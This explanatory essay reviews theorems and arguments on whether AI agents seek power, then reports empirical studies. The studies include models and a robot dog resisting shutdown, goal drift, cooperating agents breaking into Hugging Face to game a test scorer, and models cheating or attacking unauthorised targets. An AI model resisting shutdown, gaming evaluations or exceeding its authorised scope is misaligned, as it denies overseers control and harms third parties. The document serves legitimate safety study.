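*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, because trained machines are rarely optimal. The condition applies to any decision-making method with adjustable settings, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. The method is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its settings can change its choice from an outcome in the first set to one in the second.

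Suppose every setting that leads to death can be rearranged into *n* settings that lead to survival, and no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2.

This condition is very weak. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. The procedure has no goals, but five of its six settings lead to survival. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

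A longer example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. At the start the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player can survive only by going down the ladder. If the settings attach a reward to each first move, four times as many settings favour one of the other moves as favour going down, so the player usually dies. If they instead attach a reward to what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, most settings favour surviving and leaving the first room, because far more screens are possible beyond it. Whether the procedure tends to keep the player alive therefore depends on how far ahead its targets are.

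Retargeting also depends on the algorithm's ability. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so no choice of reward for collected items could retarget it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably could be retargeted there. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train an agent for many tasks.

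Of the three formal results, this one is closest to the idea that widening grows with capability. It also helps explain why a robot like π0.7 shows so little sign of widening. A person can retarget π0.7 by telling it to put dishes in the bin, but its outcomes are arrangements of nearby objects, and nobody has shown that any instruction would make it protect its off switch. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli similarly argued that the agents of that time were not dangerous in this way because they could not learn such complicated sequences of actions.

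Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that training with different rewards would give an agent different internal goals. This would connect their theorem to wider ends, but the theorem only counts settings and does not show which goal training will produce.

### Counting plans

Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a related argument in 2023 about plans instead of goals. He considers a plan chosen at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with a plan's length affecting how likely it is to be chosen. We know only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability, such as running a detailed copy of a human brain at high speed. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. He accepts that a few such plans are safe, but he attributes the danger to the task, not to some peculiarity of the agent that attempts it.

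In an essay of January 2026, Turner replied that any claim of this kind assumes a way of selecting plans. One way is to choose plans at random, weighted by length, and discard those that fail. A system that avoids lying would select differently from the same set. Turner concludes that knowing the set of possible plans is not enough to predict which one a system will choose. He does not argue that advanced AI will be safe.

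He uses the term *alignment tax* for the chance of success that a system gives up by considering only safe plans. Positive figures in the last column of the coffee robot's table show this tax. On a 24-hour task, leaving the switch alone lowers the robot's chance of success by 17.3 percentage points. The size of the tax depends on the world, but the robot gives up that chance only if its way of selecting plans rules out unsafe ones. If no safe plan exists, any system that succeeds is dangerous, but if safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from how the system selects its plan.

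One commenter gave a strong reply, using the example of two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Closing the door will not trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on the left, because only a tiny share of the possible arrangements have that many there. In principle, a device could trap more by tracking every particle and opening and closing the door at the right moments, but the number of arrangements is still a good explanation of why an ordinary person fails. In the same way, the number of dangerous plans might explain why real attempts to use AI for such a goal would go badly, even though a safer way of choosing a plan is possible in principle.

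In the gas example, the chance of finding more than 55 of 100 particles on the left is about 14 per cent, while the chance of finding more than 5,500 of 10,000 there is less than one in 10²². The commenter did not claim to know whether plans are like gas particles, but said Turner's argument had not settled the question. Turner replied that how much the selection method matters depends on the task and its alignment tax.

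The analogy works because a person closing a door pays no attention to where the particles are, but a planner does pay attention to some features of its plans. Nearly all possible plans for a bridge would fail, yet engineers find ones that work because they look for them. Safe plans could be equally rare, and a planner could still find them if it looked for safety as well as success. Bensinger's argument is therefore strongest for a system that people select only for results.

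Turner suggests that someone might defend the weaker claim that training a system very hard for success tends to produce one that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. Unlike Bensinger's version, this claim is about what training does. Both claims concern wider means, since the danger comes from the steps taken to reach the goal.

### From useful to pursued

Neither the theorems nor the argument about plans shows that an agent will do what would help it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested how much follows from rationality alone. He considered an agent whose desires are drawn at random and which chooses according to standard decision theory. He found that it would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and leave it more choices later.

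Such biases can be real but very small. Suppose an agent has three options, two of which are certain outcomes and the third a coin toss between two other outcomes. Each of the four outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1. With no bias, the agent would choose the toss a third of the time, but it chooses it about 29 per cent of the time, because an average of two values is less likely to be extremely high than a single value.

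The biases can also oppose each other. Gallow told readers of an early draft that an agent has more plans that begin by gaining power, because having more choices later gives it more ways to continue. But these plans also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be stronger in a particular decision.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of the AI's goals. The makers of a construction robot know something about its goals, which could lead them to expect it to seek either more resources or fewer. A ten-year project gives the robot more use for steel and money than a random goal would, while training it to obey inspectors gives it a reason to leave some of that steel alone. Cappelen and colleagues also think an AI might want power too weakly to destroy humanity for it, just as a state can seek power without wiping out every rival.

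David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than that agents will seek some power. They must want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the coffee example, such concerns would count against interfering, and Thorstad asks how anyone knows that they will carry little weight.

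Thorstad objects to the theorem about optimal policies by replacing the single state of being switched off with Dreamland, an imaginary network of states that the agent can never leave. The network is huge, and each state can be reached from every other in one step. Every state is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent will regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

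The Dreamland example is good evidence that the counts depend on how someone chooses to divide the world into states. It is not an objection to the coffee calculation, which has one fixed goal and involves no counting, or to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, which also starts from a given set of values.

Thorstad also doubts that counting the ways an agent's values could be rearranged tells us what training will produce. He prefers helping an old lady across the road to robbing her. Swapping the values he gives these two outcomes would make him a robber, but he does not think he came close to becoming one, or that the many other crimes he could commit make it more likely. This objection concerns wider ends, because it is about which goals an agent comes to have. How reassuring it is depends on how reliably training teaches values.

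Thorstad argues that the best-known examples of training going wrong involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, and observed behaviour is a better test.

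Sharadin also objects, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The coffee calculation uses the simplest account, in which an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Sharadin doubts that either this account or one based on how well an action fits a goal can support dangerous convergence in general.

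The most sympathetic recent philosophical assessment is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney points out that earlier theorems assume particular kinds of reward or environment. He instead uses decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices, chance events intervene, and any final outcome can have any value. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but that this often does not let us predict what an agent will choose.

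Many options cannot be ranked by power unless the agent's goal is known. The keys to a steel yard would be more useful than the keys to a bakery to a robot that wants to build a bridge, but less useful to one that wants to make bread. If a robot could have both sets of keys without giving anything up, having both would be at least as good as having either one, whatever its goal.

Tarsney argues that convergence is more useful for predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could serve any goal at least as well as it could with less power. His conclusion is therefore more relevant to a superintelligent system than to a robot on a building site, whose realistic options for gaining power are mostly modest ones, such as a second crane or a larger budget. The conclusion is still about wider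 means, because the agent's final goal stays the same however much power it gains.

### Keeping the same goal

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. A robot that switches from wanting a bridge to wanting a car park no longer has the goal of building a bridge, so it isn't failing to pursue one of its goals. The switch might therefore stop the bridge from being built without being irrational.

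A critic, whom one of the paper's writers quotes in an online discussion, replied that AIs may well have preferences that protect themselves. Such an agent would judge every future state of the world by the values it has now. In symbols, it would maximise

E[Σₜ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)],

where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and *V*₀ is the agent's present set of values. The critic expects people to build AIs like this, because humans are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that are not.

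Both sides may be right. Rationality alone might not forbid a robot from changing its goal, but a robot that judges the future by its present values has the same sort of reason to resist reprogramming as the coffee robot has to block its switch. The same sort of penalty in its objective could outweigh that reason. Resisting reprogramming would be a wider means, whereas a change of goal could give the robot a wider end or, just as easily, a narrower one.

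## Whether agents go beyond their tasks more as they grow more capable

The theorems and the coffee calculation show what would help an agent, but only observation can show whether real agents act on it. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from software agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer, and the best evidence from a robot is one small test.

### A robot dog and its shutdown button

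Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told a language model to patrol a room using a robot dog. The model saw through the dog's camera and sent the dog movement commands. The room had a big red button marked as the dog's shutdown button. According to Palisade Research's *Technical Report* of February 2026, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown after it saw a person press the button. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown made this rarer, but it still happened in some simulated trials.

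With only ten trials, three occurrences would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the real dog may have behaved just like the simulated one. The physical trials show that this can happen on a real machine, and the simulated trials give a better idea of how often.

The length of a task hardly matters when an agent can tell that it will be interrupted. The coffee robot faced a 1 per cent chance of interruption each hour, so blocking its switch was worth the effort only on longer jobs. The model directing the dog had a strong reason to interfere even if the patrol was short, because it had already seen someone press the button and the patrol was almost certain to end early unless the model interfered.

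The result can be explained by the model using wider means only to complete the patrol, because the robot dog cannot patrol once it has shut down. Testing whether the model also valued staying on for its own sake would require pressing the shutdown button after the patrol was over.

The example of interference that Palisade gives required no physical skill, so a model directing a clumsier robot dog could have done the same. Many household robots divide the work between a model that chooses the next step and a policy that moves the arm. The result is a reason to worry about the model that chooses the steps, especially if it is a general language model with access to the robot's software. A policy that only turns images into arm movements has no comparable way to interfere.

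### The same conflict in software

Palisade had already found this behaviour in software agents. Jeremy Schlatter and others there gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses its results.

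That pattern fits with more capable models going further beyond their tasks, but the thirteen models differed in training as well as in ability. When the researchers added a request to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. All three are strong models, so training is a more likely explanation for such a large gap than capability. Even Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

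Thorstad accepts that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. He denies that we can learn much from this about situations where a machine's actions would lead to catastrophe. He points out that the maths problems were a single task and involved no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one model. His point about the one model is fair, but it applies only if someone thought to give the clearer instructions. Without them, all three of the strongest models resisted nearly every time.

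The Google DeepMind interpretability team, which studies how networks work internally, looked for the cause in a similar setting. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an agent that must collect several problems and submit all the answers at the end. If it shuts down when told to, it cannot submit anything. Two of its instructions therefore conflict, and nobody has told it which one matters more. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions and counted how often it complied immediately:

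| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, which counted only successful resistance. Much of the non-compliance the team counted in the first version was fairly harmless, such as submitting the answers early. When Gemini did not comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning was about finishing the maths task or saving its work. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also complied fully over 500 runs.

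The last row of the table gives the test that was missing from the robot dog experiment. Once the model had submitted its answers, staying on no longer helped with the task, and the model stopped resisting. A thousand runs without resistance would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 0.3 per cent. Similarly, a strong chess program protects its pawns only as long as they help it win. The result is good evidence that the model used wider means to do its task, but no sign that it had a goal beyond the task.

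These results still call for caution, because Gemini often treated the shutdown message as a possible trick. It questioned whether the message was part of the real puzzle in a third of the runs where it failed to comply with the original instructions, and in 89 per cent of the failures in the version with an advance warning. Runs in which a model treats the threat as fake are poor evidence about self-preservation. Google DeepMind concludes that the setting is too noisy to confirm or rule out a mild preference for staying on.

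A small independent replication on one model also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance. In a week-long project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety training, a participant repeated Palisade's test on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent of Palisade's 1,000. With instructions in Google DeepMind's style, it resisted in none of another 100 runs, though a sample that small could miss a resistance rate of up to about 3 per cent. Google DeepMind's team also tried Palisade's clarified instructions and found them less effective than its own, which helps explain why Palisade had reported that clarification did not fully work.

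Readers of the Google DeepMind post disagreed about whether this is reassuring. One commenter argued that the model had worked out that staying on was useful but had given more weight to its instructions. If so, an owner has to forbid each unwanted method separately, because an instruction about shutdown would not stop a model from reporting its owner to the government. The commenter also expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning.

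One of the researchers replied that a model might resist shutdown because it would stop the model's current task, or because training might have left the model with a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it can. The researcher thought the first reason explained everything in the experiment. The commenter saw no need for a separate general tendency, since a model that thinks harder will notice that staying on helps with a wider range of tasks.

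Both could be right about the experiment, because they disagree about the future, which the experiment could not settle. A useful follow-up would give one model longer and longer tasks under the same ambiguous instructions and record whether it resisted more often. A modest practical lesson is that the owner of a kitchen robot should tell it that stopping takes priority over the dishes.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

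If capable agents come to pursue aims of their own, their failures should look purposeful, with the same wrong outcome turning up again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true. They ran a model many times on the same problem and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

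Suppose two robots each have to put a cup on a mark. The first always puts it 10 centimetres to the left, so its squared error of 100 is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second puts it 10 centimetres to the left or to the right, equally often. The cup's average position is on the mark, so the second robot's squared error, also 100, is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. The first robot behaves as if it wanted the cup to the left of the mark, while the second is just unreliable.

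Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software and questions about AI risk. For most tasks, the researchers took at least 30 samples per question.

Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models take longer over harder questions. But the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, split at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

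Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of small models on easy questions, but as inconsistent or more so on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

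Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, longer tasks do not make machines pursue a single goal more consistently, which counts against the widening claim. But error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, for example, error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

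The measure also counts rare misconduct as noise. Suppose an agent deliberately sabotages its shutdown in a share *p* of runs and behaves perfectly in the rest. If sabotage scores 1 and good behaviour scores 0, its bias² is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its total error is *p*, and its error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. An agent that skilfully sabotaged its shutdown in one run out of ten would have an error-incoherence of 0.9, almost as high as that of the robot that misses the mark at random.

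Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks for which they thought the training target was sound. They worry that consistent errors would come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. Soares could add that his claim is about agents that succeed at long tasks, whereas Hägele and colleagues studied the errors of agents that failed.

Part of their argument applies directly to robots. The researchers reduced variance by averaging up to 32 answers, but no one can pour the same foundation 32 times and average the results. Household robots instead notice and correct errors as they work, which can keep small variations from adding up, but only when a step can be undone.

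### Keeping to a goal over a long run

A more direct test for wider ends is to give an agent a temporary goal and see whether it drops the goal on time. For example, an owner might tell a robot to empty the cupboards so that it can wash the shelves, and then to put everything back. If the robot kept emptying cupboards after the shelves were clean, it would have turned an instrumental goal into a final one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this *intrinsification* in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Kokotajlo and his co-author described the same route from wider means to wider ends, in which an agent keeps pursuing money out of habit.

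Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of it in a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent had to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but its instructions told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that this phase was over and sell its shares in polluting companies. In another version, the agent had one goal throughout, but received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about rivals who were succeeding with the opposite goal. None of these messages told it to change its goal.

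The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and all four drifted from their goals to some degree. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. When messages put pressure on the agents, drift depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. On a drift scale from 0 to 1, agents whose plainly worded goal was profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those whose goal was low emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents that their assigned goal was their one and only goal reduced drift significantly. In the hardest setting, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

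Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the only pressure came from messages, newer and more capable models stayed closer to their goals, and every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps.

The agents drifted more when they took over from a weaker agent. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it. Many continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting across the settings. The agents also drifted more after taking over from a run with a 32-step temporary phase than from one with a 16-step phase. Task length therefore affected drift through the record of earlier actions that the agent could read.

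This drift does not look much like the pursuit of a new final goal. Most of the models identified the goal they were supposed to return to. They put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Similarly, a robot that put today's dishes back in the cupboard but left yesterday's on the worktop would seem careless rather than driven by a new goal. Arike and colleagues also found that agents increasingly copied patterns in their earlier actions as a run went on, which is a simpler explanation for the drift than a change in what they valued.

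In another experiment, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the instructions partway through a run without announcing the change. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, which resembles goal-content integrity, one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. But the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting was good at switching to the new goal, so the standard version may simply have failed to notice the change.

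Drift does not always keep growing as a task gets longer. In the long conversations studied in *Drift No More?* (2025), it levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. Some household robots have a similar reminder, because their high-level model receives the owner's instruction again each time it chooses the next subtask. Drift might be more of a problem for a robot that takes over a half-finished job along with another machine's notes, since it could inherit that machine's drift.

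Menon and colleagues also point out that an agent that holds firmly to its goal may be harder to correct, and that an agent with a wrong goal does less damage if it cannot stick to that goal.

### Software agents outside their task scope in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their view of why the agents did it.

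Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They tried to get a passing score anyway, and they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had found their answers, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and most of those already exchanging messages joined in quickly.

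The domino planner in *ExoPredicator* usually reported that a task was impossible, because its model included no other way to complete it. The OpenAI agents knew about computer networks, test designs and other companies, and many had days to explore them. The argument for wider means predicts this difference when a planner has a broader model. The comparison also suggests the simple precaution of giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task cannot be done.

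Most of the behaviour fits the view that the agents used wider means. One agent that had directed the work of hundreds of others seemed to lose interest in the attack after the attack turned up nothing useful for the test, though its run also ended soon afterwards. But the agents were pursuing a passing score, and OpenAI had no use for one on an impossible task. Christiano expected that training might produce systems that pursue reward, or something correlated with reward in training, and a test score is a plausible example. If so, the agents had the wrong goal from the start, and the attack was a means to it.

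Some agents also risked failing their own tests to get information for the others. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Helping another agent pass doesn't improve an agent's own score, so this comes closer to a wider goal than anything in the shutdown studies. However, some of the agents that took this risk had little to lose, because they thought they had already ruined their own chances of passing.

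It is hard to say how much of this came from capability. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Some had large budgets, and the agents had found an unplanned way to communicate. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, and METR warns that the AI systems it used to analyse much of the material were often unreliable.

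Counts of smaller lapses better show how common such behaviour is. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model tried to cheat at least occasionally in its cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. AISI counts a model as cheating if it does something out of scope or prohibited to achieve the task's goal. These figures therefore measure wider means, and would not include a model with goals of its own unless it also cheated at its task.

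Later that month, some agents in AISI's own tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 such actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in 35, took the other 2, both in a single run. Most of the 19 belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they are poor evidence of a general difference between the models. OpenAI says its model was trying to find a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack, so this was again a wider means of doing the assigned task. The instructions named the permitted targets but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed, as a missing instruction did in the shutdown studies.

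Comparing two successive models from the same company is the most useful way to test whether agents go beyond their tasks more as they grow more capable. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and describes it as much more capable at cybersecurity than GPT-5.6 Sol. If capability alone made agents go beyond their tasks, Astra should do so more often than Sol in every kind of test.

OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, suggest that agents go beyond their tasks less as they grow more capable. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely to take harmful unauthorised actions while browsing or doing office work. In its system card, OpenAI credits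 improvements throughout training, from the choice of data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

AISI found the opposite in its simulations, where Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Training may explain the disagreement. A developer can teach a model to respect the kinds of boundary that appear in the developer's own tests, but the model may still cross a boundary that nobody foresaw. Between the same two models, the rate of unauthorised behaviour fell in one set of tests and rose in another, so greater capability alone does not determine whether the rate rises or falls.

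A machine on a building site would probably have the same opportunities to go beyond its task through its software. The language model directing it might have access to the schedule, the orders and the inspection records. Changing one of these could take a single command, whereas forcing a locked gate takes time and someone may see it happen. The machine's skill at bricklaying would not affect how easily the model could change the records, and the owner could block the model's access to the inspection records without making the machine any worse at laying bricks.
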